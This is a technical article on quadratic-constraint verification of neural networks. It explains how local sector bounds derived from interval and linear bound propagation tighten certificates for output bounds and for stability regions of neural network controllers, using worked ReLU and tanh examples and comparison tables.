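# Local sector bounds from interval propagation in quadratic-constraint analysis of neural networks

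## Activation functions as quadratic constraints, and why global ones are loose

A neural network alternates linear steps with a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Quadratic-constraint analysis is a method for proving claims about such a network that hold for infinitely many inputs, for example that small changes to an image never change its label, or that a controller always steers a vehicle back to its lane. The method replaces each activation function with quadratic inequalities that the function satisfies. It then checks the claim with a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem that has a linear objective and requires a matrix to be positive semidefinite. A proof found this way holds for the real network, but the method misses many true claims because other functions usually satisfy the same inequalities.

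Local sector bounds remove some of this looseness. Interval propagation, a layer-by-layer calculation that takes little compute, gives an interval containing every possible input to a given activation function. The inequalities then need to hold only on that interval, where they can be much tighter.

### The network and two questions about it

A feedforward network passes an input vector x through L hidden layers. Starting from w⁰ = x, layer i computes

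vⁱ = Wⁱwⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ,  wⁱ = φ(vⁱ),

where the matrix Wⁱ holds the weights, the vector bⁱ holds the biases, and the activation function φ acts on each entry separately. The output is f(x) = Wᴸ⁺¹wᴸ + bᴸ⁺¹. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and the number that enters its activation function, an entry of vⁱ, is its pre-activation. Two activation functions matter most here. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, v): it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that stays close to v near zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1.

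One question is whether every input in a given set produces a safe output. In image classification, the inputs might be all images whose pixels differ from a given picture by at most ε, and an output is safe if the correct class keeps the highest score. The other question is which initial states converge to the equilibrium when the network controls a physical system, the plant, in a feedback loop. The plant's state evolves as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with u(k) = f(x(k)). The initial states that converge form the region of attraction, and the part for which an analysis proves convergence is the certified region.

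Testing cannot settle either question. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that simulation from random starting points gives no formal guarantee. Checking exactly whether all outputs are safe is NP-hard in general, according to *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019). Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, timed an exact mixed-integer solver on small random ReLU networks. It took 0.04 seconds on average with one hidden layer and 26 seconds with two, and they list no exact values for three or more.

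### The sector inequality

A quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a function satisfies on a stated domain. The basic example is the sector condition. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β], with α ≤ β, if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for all v.

The product is nonnegative exactly when φ(v) lies between αv and βv, that is, when the graph of φ at v lies between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β. The sector is global if the inequality holds for every real v and local if it needs to hold only on some interval.

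Both ReLU and tanh lie in the global sector [0, 1], which means that φ(v)(v − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v. For ReLU, the second factor is zero when v ≥ 0 and the first is zero when v < 0, so the product is always zero and the graph runs along the edges of the sector. For tanh, the output has the same sign as v and is never larger in magnitude, so the two factors never have opposite signs. The sector condition depends on the ratio of output to input, not on whether the output is bounded. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) derives the condition from the premise that tanh and ReLU are both bounded, but ReLU grows without limit.

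A sector through the origin also requires φ(0) = 0. The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) fails this condition because it equals 1/2 at zero, although its slope lies between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues cover such functions with a slope restriction, which requires the chord between any two points of the graph to have a slope in [α, β]. They apply the same restriction to pairs of different neurons, since all neurons share one activation function, and they add constraints for functions with bounded values. For ReLU they use an exact description from earlier work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. An output y equals max(0, v) exactly when y(y − v) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v.

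### From inequalities to a proof

The S-procedure, a technique from robust control (the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain systems), combines the many small inequalities into one statement about the network. The vector ξ = (x, w¹, …, wᴸ, 1) stacks the input, all activation outputs and the constant 1. Every pre-activation is a linear function of ξ, so each quadratic constraint on a neuron becomes a quadratic form ξᵀMξ. Fazlyab and colleagues group the terms into three matrices.

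- M_in describes the input set. If each coordinate xⱼ lies between limits lⱼ and uⱼ, then (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0, and M_in is a sum of these expressions with nonnegative coefficients.
- M_mid describes the activations. With sector constraints alone, its quadratic form is the sum over all neurons of λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0.
- M_out encodes the claim, in such a way that ξᵀM_outξ ≤ 0 exactly when the claim is true. For the claim cᵀf(x) ≤ d, the quadratic form is 2(cᵀf(x) − d).

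The coefficients in M_in and M_mid are the multipliers. Each gives a weight to one constraint, and the solver chooses their values. A multiplier must be nonnegative if its constraint is an inequality and may take either sign if the constraint is an equality. The test is whether some choice of multipliers achieves

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the quadratic form of the sum is at most zero for every vector ξ.

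This proves the claim for every input in the set. Running the network on an input gives a corresponding ξ. For that ξ, the M_in term is nonnegative because the input belongs to the set, and the M_mid term is nonnegative because the activations satisfy their constraints. The three terms add up to at most zero, so the M_out term cannot be positive, and the claim holds for that input. The matrices depend linearly on the multipliers and on d, so a semidefinite program can also search for the smallest d that the method can prove. For a feedback loop, the claim to prove is instead that an energy-like function of the state decreases at every step.

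A single neuron shows the mechanism in full. Let f(x) = tanh x with |x| ≤ 1/2, and ask by how much x can exceed the output y = tanh x. The input constraint is 1/4 − x² ≥ 0 and the global sector gives y(x − y) ≥ 0. With multipliers 1 and 2,

(1/4 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + (x − y − 1/2) = −y² − (x − y − 1/2)².

The right-hand side is nonpositive for all x and y, so this identity certifies x − tanh x ≤ 1/2. The true maximum is about 0.038, at x = 1/2.

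No choice of multipliers proves x − tanh x ≤ 0.1, even though the inequality holds by a wide margin for the allowed inputs. The pair x = 1/2, y = 0 satisfies the input constraint and the sector constraint but violates the claim, so at that point the sum of the three terms is positive for every choice of nonnegative multipliers. The pair is not on the graph of tanh, but the constraints do not exclude it. An infeasible program therefore does not show that the claim is false. Fazlyab and colleagues call it a false positive when a safe network fails the test in this way.

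Conservatism is the gap between what is true of the network and what the analysis can prove. It can come from loose constraints, or from combining the constraints in a weighted sum. A claim can follow from several constraints together even when no choice of multipliers proves it. The ReLU experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues isolate this second cause, because their constraints describe each neuron exactly. For random networks with one hidden layer, the true maximum output averaged 1.07 and the certified bound 1.12. With two hidden layers, the averages were 2.04 and 2.52. These experiments already used intervals from interval propagation, so the two-layer bound was nearly a quarter above the true maximum even with exact constraints and local information.

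### How loose the global sector is

The global sector [0, 1] contains every function gv with a fixed gain g between 0 and 1, as well as functions whose gain varies with the input. A proof based on this sector must therefore also hold for g = 0, a neuron whose output is always zero. Near the origin, tanh behaves very differently from such a neuron. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, its output is at least 99.6 per cent of its input.

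Adding more global constraints on tanh does not exclude the zero function. Its slope is zero on every chord, so it satisfies the slope restriction with [0, 1], including the version for pairs of neurons, and its values lie between −1 and 1, as those of tanh do. Fazlyab and colleagues found that pairwise constraints do tighten output bounds, especially in deeper networks. But they still allow the zero function, because none of them contains a positive lower bound on the gain. No such bound exists over the whole real line, since tanh v / v tends to zero as v grows.

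For a feedback controller with zero biases, a certificate based on the global sector alone can prove convergence only if the plant is already stable without control. This is because the certificate also covers the loop in which every neuron outputs zero, and in that loop the controller does nothing. An inverted pendulum falls over without control, so no such certificate exists for it, however well the network balances it.

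In the one-state loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.5 tanh(x(k)), the global sector shows only that each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2, which allows growth. No global analysis could rule growth out, because the loop diverges from distant states such as x = 10, where the next state is about 11.5. Inside the interval from −2 to 2, however, tanh x is at least 0.48 times x in magnitude, so the factor lies between 0.7 and 0.96 and every trajectory that starts there shrinks towards zero.

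Yin and colleagues say the global sector is often too coarse for stability analysis. Their pendulum controller is a tanh network with two layers of 32 neurons, and they analyse it assuming that the first-layer pre-activations stay within ±0.1. Restricting tanh to that range raises the lower slope of the sector from 0 to about 0.997.

### Narrowing the constraints, and where the idea comes from

The analyst first propagates intervals through the layers to bound every pre-activation over the set of interest. These intervals then give tighter slopes α and β for each neuron, or show that a ReLU neuron acts as the identity or outputs zero throughout the set. Finally, the analyst solves the semidefinite program with the tighter constraints. In the single-neuron example, the interval |x| ≤ 1/2 raises α from 0 to 0.924, and the certified bound on x − tanh x falls from 0.5 to 0.038, which is the true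 maximum.

The certificate remains sound because its proof uses the activation constraints only at vectors ξ that come from runs of the network on the chosen inputs. If the intervals contain all pre-activations from those runs, the tighter constraints hold at every such ξ. For tanh, narrowing a sector changes only the numbers inside M_mid, so the size of the program stays the same. Feedback loops require an extra argument because their intervals depend on a region of states that the analysis has not yet certified.

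Control engineers used local sectors for actuators that reach a limit decades before anyone applied them to neural networks. A motor limited to one unit of torque passes on a command q unchanged while |q| ≤ 1 and clips larger commands to that limit. The tightest sector that contains this saturation function globally is [0, 1]. If |q| never exceeds some r ≥ 1, the gain is at least 1/r, so the sector narrows to [1/r, 1]. Johansson (2002), in *Piecewise Quadratic Estimates of Domains of Attraction for Linear Systems with Saturation*, traces this local model to papers by Walker and McClamroch in 1967 and Weissenberger in 1968. He credits Pittet and colleagues (1997) and Hindi and Boyd (1998) with computing the resulting stability regions by semidefinite programming. Johansson also counts the sector description as a source of conservatism. On three two-dimensional examples, he obtained larger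 regions with an exact piecewise model of the saturation.

Fazlyab and colleagues used quadratic constraints to bound the outputs of networks with general activation functions, with interval propagation as a preliminary step. Yin and colleagues used local sectors for neural networks to analyze the stability of feedback loops, and applied a lemma from Hindi and Boyd to keep the certified region inside the range where the sectors hold. In the same year, *Reach-SDP* (2020) used quadratic constraints to bound the states that a linear plant with a network controller can reach over time. Researchers still combine local sectors with interval arithmetic, for example in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025), where a network controls a reaction-diffusion process from its boundary.

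Some recent work drops the pair of straight lines. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, fit general quadratic inequalities to the part of the activation's graph that the inputs can reach, and verify each inequality before using it. *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses a three-state feedback system to compare polynomial constraints with a local sector valid for inputs between −2.1 and 2.1. The polynomial constraints certified a region of attraction with a larger volume.

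## Computing bounds on the pre-activations

Each interval used in a local quadratic constraint must contain every value the neuron's pre-activation can take, and should be only slightly wider than that range. Finding the exact range for a neuron deep in the network is as hard as the verification problem, so analysts compute an interval that encloses it instead. Interval propagation requires the least computation. Linear propagation requires more but usually gives narrower intervals, because it keeps some of the dependence between neurons that share inputs.

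### Interval propagation

Suppose that each entry of a layer's output w lies in a known interval. Let the vector c hold the midpoints of these intervals and r their half-widths, so that w = c + δ with |δⱼ| ≤ rⱼ. The next pre-activations are Wc + b + Wδ. In row i, the last term is at most the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and it reaches this value when each δⱼ sits at the end of its range that matches the sign of Wᵢⱼ. Therefore

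Wc + b − |W|r ≤ v ≤ Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. Yin and colleagues use this formula to obtain their local sectors. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease, so applying the activation function to the two ends of each interval gives an interval for the output. Its midpoint and half-width supply the next c and r, and the calculation repeats until the last layer.

Each step encloses every value that the previous intervals allow, so the final intervals contain all true pre-activations. The first-layer intervals are exact if the input set is a box, because the inputs then vary independently. If the input set is a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the half-width of a first-layer interval is ε times the length of the corresponding row of W. This is a special case of a formula in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues,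 2026). From the second layer on, the intervals can be wider than the true ranges.

### A network with six neurons

A small ReLU network shows where the excess comes from. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and its first layer has the pre-activations

v₁ = x₁ + x₂,  v₂ = x₁ − x₂,  v₃ = 0.5x₁ + 3,  v₄ = 0.5x₂ − 1.

With wᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ), the second layer and the output are

z₁ = w₁ + w₂ − w₃,  z₂ = w₁ − w₂ + w₄,  y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

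Interval propagation puts v₁ and v₂ in [−2, 2], v₃ in [2.5, 3.5] and v₄ in [−1.5, −0.5]. The third neuron is active, meaning its pre-activation is never negative, so w₃ = v₃. The fourth is inactive, meaning its pre-activation is never positive, so w₄ = 0. The first two are unstable, meaning the intervals do not determine the sign of their pre-activations.

The first-layer outputs then have midpoints c = (1, 1, 3, 0) and half-widths r = (1, 1, 0.5, 0). The resulting intervals are −1 ± 2.5, or [−3.5, 1.5], for z₁ and [−2, 2] for z₂. Both neurons look unstable, and the output is at most 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

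The true range of z₁ is [−3, −1.5], so its neuron always outputs zero. The true maximum of y is 2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

### Lost dependence, and its growth with depth

z₁ could reach 1.5 only if w₁ = 2, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 2.5 at the same time. The first value requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1. Both also require x₁ = 1, but the third requires x₁ = −1. Interval propagation stores only one interval per neuron, so it cannot rule out this combination.

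Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, isolate the effect by leaving out the activation functions. Two linear layers W¹ and W² map an input box with half-widths r to a set with exact half-widths |W²W¹|r, but interval propagation gives |W²||W¹|r. In the exact formula, positive and negative terms can cancel before the absolute values are taken. In the example, v₁ + v₂ equals 2x₁ and ranges over [−2, 2], but adding the two intervals gives [−4, 4]. The two formulas agree for every box only if, for each input-output pair, the products of weights along all connecting paths have the same sign.

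The overestimate from interval propagation compounds from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues measure it by tightness, the exact width divided by the width from interval propagation. For two linear layers with independent Gaussian weights and d hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected widths is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for d = 500. For L layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, interval propagation overestimates the expected width by a factor of more than 5,000. Smaller initial weights do not improve tightness, since they shrink both widths equally.

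Training a network for tight intervals can make them much tighter, but can also reduce its accuracy. On the image data set CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured tightness for very small boxes around the images. A four-layer network trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 2/255 had a tightness of 0.001, so its intervals were about a thousand times too wide. When they trained the same architecture to minimize a loss computed from interval propagation, tightness rose to 0.803, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 81.2 to 63.0 per cent. The ordinary training of controllers and classifiers does not encourage tight intervals.

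Some limits of interval propagation do not depend on how the network is trained. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval propagation cannot prove.

### Linear propagation

Linear propagation bounds each pre-activation from above and below by linear functions of the network input x. The linear steps of the network need no approximation, and neither do active or inactive ReLU neurons. For an unstable neuron with interval [l, u], the method encloses the graph between two lines:

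sv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the lowest line that bounds the graph from above. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope s from 0 to 1.

Back-substitution then carries the bound from a chosen neuron back to the input. For an upper bound it works as follows.

1. Write the chosen pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
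2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Insert v = Ww + b, add up the coefficients, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until only x remains.
4. Maximize the resulting linear function over the input set. For a box, this means setting each input to one end of its range.

A lower bound uses the opposite lines and a minimum. In the example, the upper line for w₁ and w₂ is v/2 + 1, and w₃ equals v₃ exactly. This gives

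z₁ ≤ (v₁/2 + 1) + (v₂/2 + 1) − v₃ = 0.5x₁ − 1 ≤ −0.5.

The terms in x₂ cancel, which cannot happen in interval propagation. The bound proves that the first neuron of the second layer is inactive, so only ReLU(z₂) remains. Since z₂ ≤ 2, the output bound falls from 3.5 to its true value of 2.

An older variant instead moves forward through the layers and stores linear bounds for each neuron. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) applies it to a small steering network whose output must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give [0, 22], which is too loose to prove this, while the linear expressions give [6, 16]. The forward variant can still lose track of terms that depend on the same neuron. In an example from *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022), it uses a neuron's upper bound in one term and its lower bound in another.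 Back-substitution avoids this by adding the neuron's coefficients before choosing which linear bound to use.

Drawing the lines requires first computing an interval for every unstable neuron. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, recommend back-substitution from each of these neurons in turn as the simplest and tightest approach. Another option, which needs less computation, takes all the intervals from interval propagation and runs a single back-substitution from the output. In the example, this option still treats z₁ as unstable on [−3.5, 1.5] and uses the line 0.3z₁ + 1.05 for its neuron. The output bound is then 2.6, whatever lower slopes are chosen.

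### Choosing the lower slopes

CROWN, a widely used form of linear propagation, sets each lower slope s to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the two lines. According to *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020), this rule makes CROWN's enclosure tighter than Fast-Lin's, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope.

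A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound on the quantity of interest. For z₂, the positive weight of w₁ calls for its upper line and the negative weight of w₂ for its lower line, so

z₂ ≤ v₁/2 + 1 − sv₂ = (0.5 − s)x₁ + (0.5 + s)x₂ + 1.

The maximum over the inputs is 2 for every s between 0 and 0.5. Under CROWN's rule, s = 1 here, which gives a maximum of 3. CROWN also gives z₁ ≥ −4.5, which is looser than the bound z₁ ≥ −3.5 from interval propagation. An analyst who computes both kinds of bound should therefore keep the tighter one at each end.

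α-CROWN treats the lower slopes as adjustable parameters. It is named after the usual symbol for the slope, written s here because α already denotes a sector bound. The method starts from CROWN's slopes, computes the bound, and uses the bound's gradient to move each slope in the direction that tightens it. After each step, it resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. For z₂ at s = 1, the derivative of the upper bound is 2, so a step of size 0.25 lowers s to 0.5 and the bound to 2. Every slope in [0, 1] gives a valid line, so the analyst can stop the search at any time and keep a sound bound, even if it has not found the best slopes.

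*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes choices that the basic algorithm leaves open. Luna, their C++ program, optimizes the lower and upper output bounds separately because the best slopes for each can differ. It also keeps separate slopes for the back-substitutions that start at intermediate neurons. The optimization objective includes only the output bound, so a step could loosen an intermediate interval. To prevent this, Luna keeps the tightest interval found so far.

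The table below compares the options for the six-neuron network. The rows for linear propagation use only the bounds from that method, without using interval propagation at the second layer.

| Method | z₁ | z₂ | Output at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [−3.5, 1.5] | [−2, 2] | 3.5 |
| Interval propagation, then one back-substitution from the output | [−3.5, 1.5] | [−2, 2] | 2.6 |
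| Linear propagation with CROWN's slopes | [−4.5, −0.5] | [−3, 3] | 3 |
| Linear propagation with optimized slopes | [−3, −0.5] | [−2, 2] | 2 |
| True values | [−3, −1.5] | [−2, 2] | 2 |

### Lines for sigmoid and tanh

S-shaped functions need different lines because they curve in both directions. LeCates and Wu distinguish three cases for the sigmoid. On an interval of positive numbers, the graph bends downwards, so the chord between its ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. On an interval of negative numbers, the chord lies above the graph and any tangent lies below it. If the interval extends on both sides of zero, the upper line passes through the left end of the graph and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero, while the lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve at a point to the left of zero. The same rules apply to tanh because tanh v = 2σ(2v)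 − 1, where σ is the sigmoid.

For tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs in [−0.5, 0.5], interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 tanh 1 ≈ 1.523. The true maximum is 0.924, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0. The upper line from the third case touches tanh at about 0.458, and back-substitution with this line gives 0.925. The line that touches tanh at 0.5 is also valid, and it gives a bound equal to the true maximum.

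*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) automates this adjustment. The sigmoid has slope a at ±t, where t = arccosh(1/(2a) − 1). The tangent at t gives the upper line, av + σ(t) − at, and the tangent at −t gives the lower line, av + σ(−t) + at. Both lines depend smoothly on a, so gradient steps can tune the slope of each, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. The method first computes the range of slopes for which the upper line stays above the curve, and the range for which the lower line stays below it, over the whole interval. Its starting intervals can come from plain interval propagation.

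### Speed and tightness in current tools

According to Li and colleagues, one back-substitution takes about as long as computing a gradient of the network. The total time depends on how many intermediate neurons need their own pass and how many times α-CROWN repeats the calculation. LeCates and Wu ran 20 optimization steps per instance on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 67 million. On one GPU, the average time per instance ranged across the sets from 2.3 to 14.5 seconds for Luna and from 7.7 to 25.4 seconds for auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN. Both finished every instance within the 300-second limit.

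The two programs returned average output widths within 4 per cent of each other on ten of the sets, and Luna's were 10 per cent narrower on the eleventh. This shows how much the implementation matters, but agreement between two versions of α-CROWN is no evidence that either is close to the true range. We can also learn little from these results about S-shaped activations, because all the networks use ReLU and Luna does not yet optimize the lines for sigmoid neurons.

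Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that α-CROWN's lines for ReLU are as good as possible when a layer's pre-activations fill a whole box. The remaining looseness comes from the box, because the pre-activations that the network can reach usually fill only part of it.

In the six-neuron network, for example, the pair (v₁, v₂) never leaves the diamond |v₁| + |v₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box given by interval propagation. With these slopes, the tightest upper bound on w₁ + w₂ that holds over the whole box is (v₁ + v₂)/2 + 2, but (v₁ + v₂)/2 + 1 holds over the diamond. Back-substitution with the tighter bound gives z₁ ≤ −1.5, which is the exact maximum, whereas the usual lines gave z₁ ≤ −0.5.

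The problem is worse for Euclidean balls, since the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues describe the reachable set more closely, using conditions derived from a semidefinite program. On five image classifiers, under Euclidean perturbations, they raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 per cent over earlier methods. They also note that bound propagation usually weakens as the input set grows, because more neurons become unstable and the lines bounding each of them move apart.

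The description of the input set can lose the dependence between inputs before propagation begins. Le and colleagues verify a network that reconstructs images from radio signals, where one unknown phase error rotates all received symbols together. Giving each symbol its own interval would allow every symbol to rotate differently, so Le and colleagues instead add the rotation to the network as an extra linear layer with two uncertain inputs. For their largest model, this reduced the median certified bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases certified as safe rose from 19 to 192.

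All these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but most tools compute them in floating point. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees hold only up to rounding errors. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not fully solve this problem. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains for a sum of numbers, the verifier bounds the rounding error for one order of additions, but a deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order.

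## Local sectors for tanh and other smooth activations

Once the analyst has an interval for a neuron's pre-activation v, they find the narrowest sector that contains the activation's graph over that interval. For tanh, this takes one or two evaluations of the function. The sector is tight on short intervals but loose on long ones, where other quadratic constraints do better.

### Sectors through the origin

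The line from the origin to the point (v, tanh v) has slope tanh(v)/v. This slope is the average of the derivative 1 − tanh² between 0 and v. The derivative equals 1 at zero and falls as v moves away in either direction, so the average falls too. On the symmetric interval [−δ, δ], the slope therefore approaches 1 near zero and reaches its least value at the two ends. The local sector is

[tanh(δ)/δ, 1],

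and no narrower sector through the origin contains the graph. The table gives the lower slope for several values of δ. The last column gives the sector's height at v = δ, which is δ − tanh δ.

| δ | Lower slope | Height of the sector at v = δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 1.036 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 2.005 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 4.000 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 19.000 |

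For small δ, the lower slope is about 1 − δ²/3, so doubling the interval quadruples the gap between the slope and 1. For large δ, the lower slope is about 1/δ. Overestimating the interval can therefore make the sector bound much looser. If a neuron's true range is ±1 but interval propagation gives ±3, the lower slope is 0.332 instead of 0.762.

If the interval [l, u] contains zero but is not symmetric, the end farther from zero determines the lower slope, and the upper slope remains 1. If the interval excludes zero, the upper slope also falls below 1. For 0 < l < u, the sector is [tanh(u)/u, tanh(l)/l], so [0.5, 1.5] gives about [0.603, 0.924]. The mirrored interval [−1.5, −0.5] has the same sector, because tanh(v)/v does not depend on the sign of v.

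Fazlyab and colleagues give one formula for all intervals that exclude zero, but for negative intervals it gives the two slopes in reverse order. The sector inequality still holds because swapping α and β doesn't change the product (w − αv)(βv − w). A program that assumes α ≤ β elsewhere needs to sort the slopes first.

These ratios still appear in recent work on feedback loops, such as *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025). *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) also uses them for intervals on one side of zero, but for intervals that contain zero it uses −|v| ≤ tanh v ≤ |v|. This bound is looser than the global sector [0, 1] because it allows outputs with the opposite sign to v, and it does not use the interval's length.

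The sigmoid needs a sector through (0, 1/2) instead of the origin. Since σ(v) = 1/2 + tanh(v/2)/2, its sector on [−δ, δ] is [tanh(δ/2)/(2δ), 1/4]. For δ = 1, the lower slope is 0.231. In *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023) start from the global sector, [0, 1/4], and call it very conservative.

### Sectors through an equilibrium

A feedback loop may have an equilibrium where some pre-activations are not zero, for example because the network has biases. Let v* be a pre-activation's value at the equilibrium. A stability proof needs constraints that allow only the output φ(v*) when v = v*. Otherwise the constraints would also cover systems that move away from the equilibrium, and no proof of convergence could succeed.

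Yin and colleagues therefore define the offset local sector, whose lines pass through (v*, φ(v*)). With Δv = v − v* and Δφ = φ(v) − φ(v*), the condition is

(Δφ − αΔv)(βΔv − Δφ) ≥ 0 for all v in [l, u],

where the interval must contain v*. For tanh, they set β = 1 and take the smaller of two chord slopes for α:

α = min( (tanh u − tanh v*)/(u − v*), (tanh v* − tanh l)/(v* − l) ).

This formula uses only the chords from v* to the ends of the interval. To see why that is enough, let s(v) be the slope of the chord between v* and v, which is the average of the derivative g = 1 − tanh² between the two points. Suppose v* ≥ 0, since the other case follows by symmetry.

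As v moves right from v*, g falls, so each new value is below the average s, and s falls. As v moves left from v*, g rises until v reaches zero and then falls. The average s rises while g(v) is above it and starts to fall once g(v) drops below it. After that, s stays above g(v) because each new value of g is lower than the last, so s keeps falling. The chord slope s therefore has a single peak and no dip, and its minimum over [l, u] is at l or u.

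The proof uses only the fact that the derivative has one peak, so the formula also works for the sigmoid. It can fail for other smooth activations, such as GELU, which is vΦ(v), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. GELU's derivative dips below zero before it rises. For v* = −3 and the interval [−4, 1], the chords to the ends have slopes of about −0.004 and 0.211, but the chord to v = −1 has slope −0.077. A sector based on the endpoint formula would exclude part of the graph, and a certificate that used it would be unsound.

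Yin and colleagues remark that the upper slope can be tightened further. This is possible whenever v* is not zero, because the derivative of tanh is below 1 everywhere except at zero. The slope of a chord from v* is the average of the derivative over the interval it spans, so it can be close to 1 only if v* is close to zero. If v* = 0, short chords have slopes arbitrarily close to 1, so β must stay at 1.

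For v* > 0, the steepest chord from v* is tangent to the curve at a point on the other side of zero. If the interval does not reach that point, the steepest chord is the one to the lower endpoint l. With v* = 1, the tangent point is about −0.458 and the slope is 0.816, so β = 0.816 is valid for every interval. On [0, 2], α is 0.202 and the chord to zero gives β = 0.762, so the offset local sector is [0.202, 0.762], compared with [0.202, 1] if the upper slope stays at 1.

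Bounding a network's outputs involves no equilibrium, so the analyst can centre the sector at any point on the activation's graph. For tanh on [0.5, 1.5], the sector through the origin contains outputs from 0.905 to 1.386 at v = 1.5. A sector centred at (1, tanh 1) is bounded by lines of slope 0.287 and 0.599, which narrows the range at v = 1.5 to between 0.905 and 1.061.

### Closing the cone

A sector is a cone with its tip at one point of the graph. At a distance |v − v*| from the tip, its height is (β − α)|v − v*|, which grows linearly even where the curve is almost flat. On [−3, 3], the sector [0.332, 1] allows an output of 3 at v = 3, although tanh never exceeds 1.

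Bounds on the output value remove the most obvious excess. If v lies in [l, u], the output w lies in [tanh l, tanh u], and the corresponding quadratic constraint is

(w − tanh l)(tanh u − w) ≥ 0.

For a symmetric interval [−δ, δ], the sector without output bounds consists of two triangles with total area δ(δ − tanh δ). Adding the output bounds leaves a fraction tanh(δ)/δ of that area, equal to the sector's lower slope. The bounds remove two thirds of the area for δ = 3 but only 0.3 per cent for δ = 0.1, so they help most where the sector is loosest.

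Another remedy is to intersect several sectors with tips at different points. Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate this with three sectors for tanh. Newton and Papachristodoulou use two, with tips at v = m and v = −m, where the user chooses m. For the right sector, they find the steeper line by numerically solving for the tangent point on the left, as in the calculation of β above. The flatter line runs from the tip to the end of the graph at u. They construct the left sector in the same way.

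The next table compares these constraints for v in [−3, 3]. Each entry gives the range of outputs they allow at one value of v. The two sectors have their tips at v = −1 and v = 1, and both have slope bounds of 0.117 and 0.816.

| v | tanh v | One sector through the origin | The same sector with output bounds | Two sectors with output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.055 to 0.055 |
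| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.166 to 0.500 | 0.166 to 0.500 | 0.353 to 0.463 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.332 to 1.000 | 0.332 to 0.995 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.663 to 2.000 | 0.663 to 0.995 | 0.878 to 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.995 to 3.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The pair of sectors is tighter than the single sector through the origin except near zero, where the pair allows small outputs of either sign. For a feedback loop with its equilibrium at v = 0, the analyst must therefore keep the sector through the origin and can add the other two.

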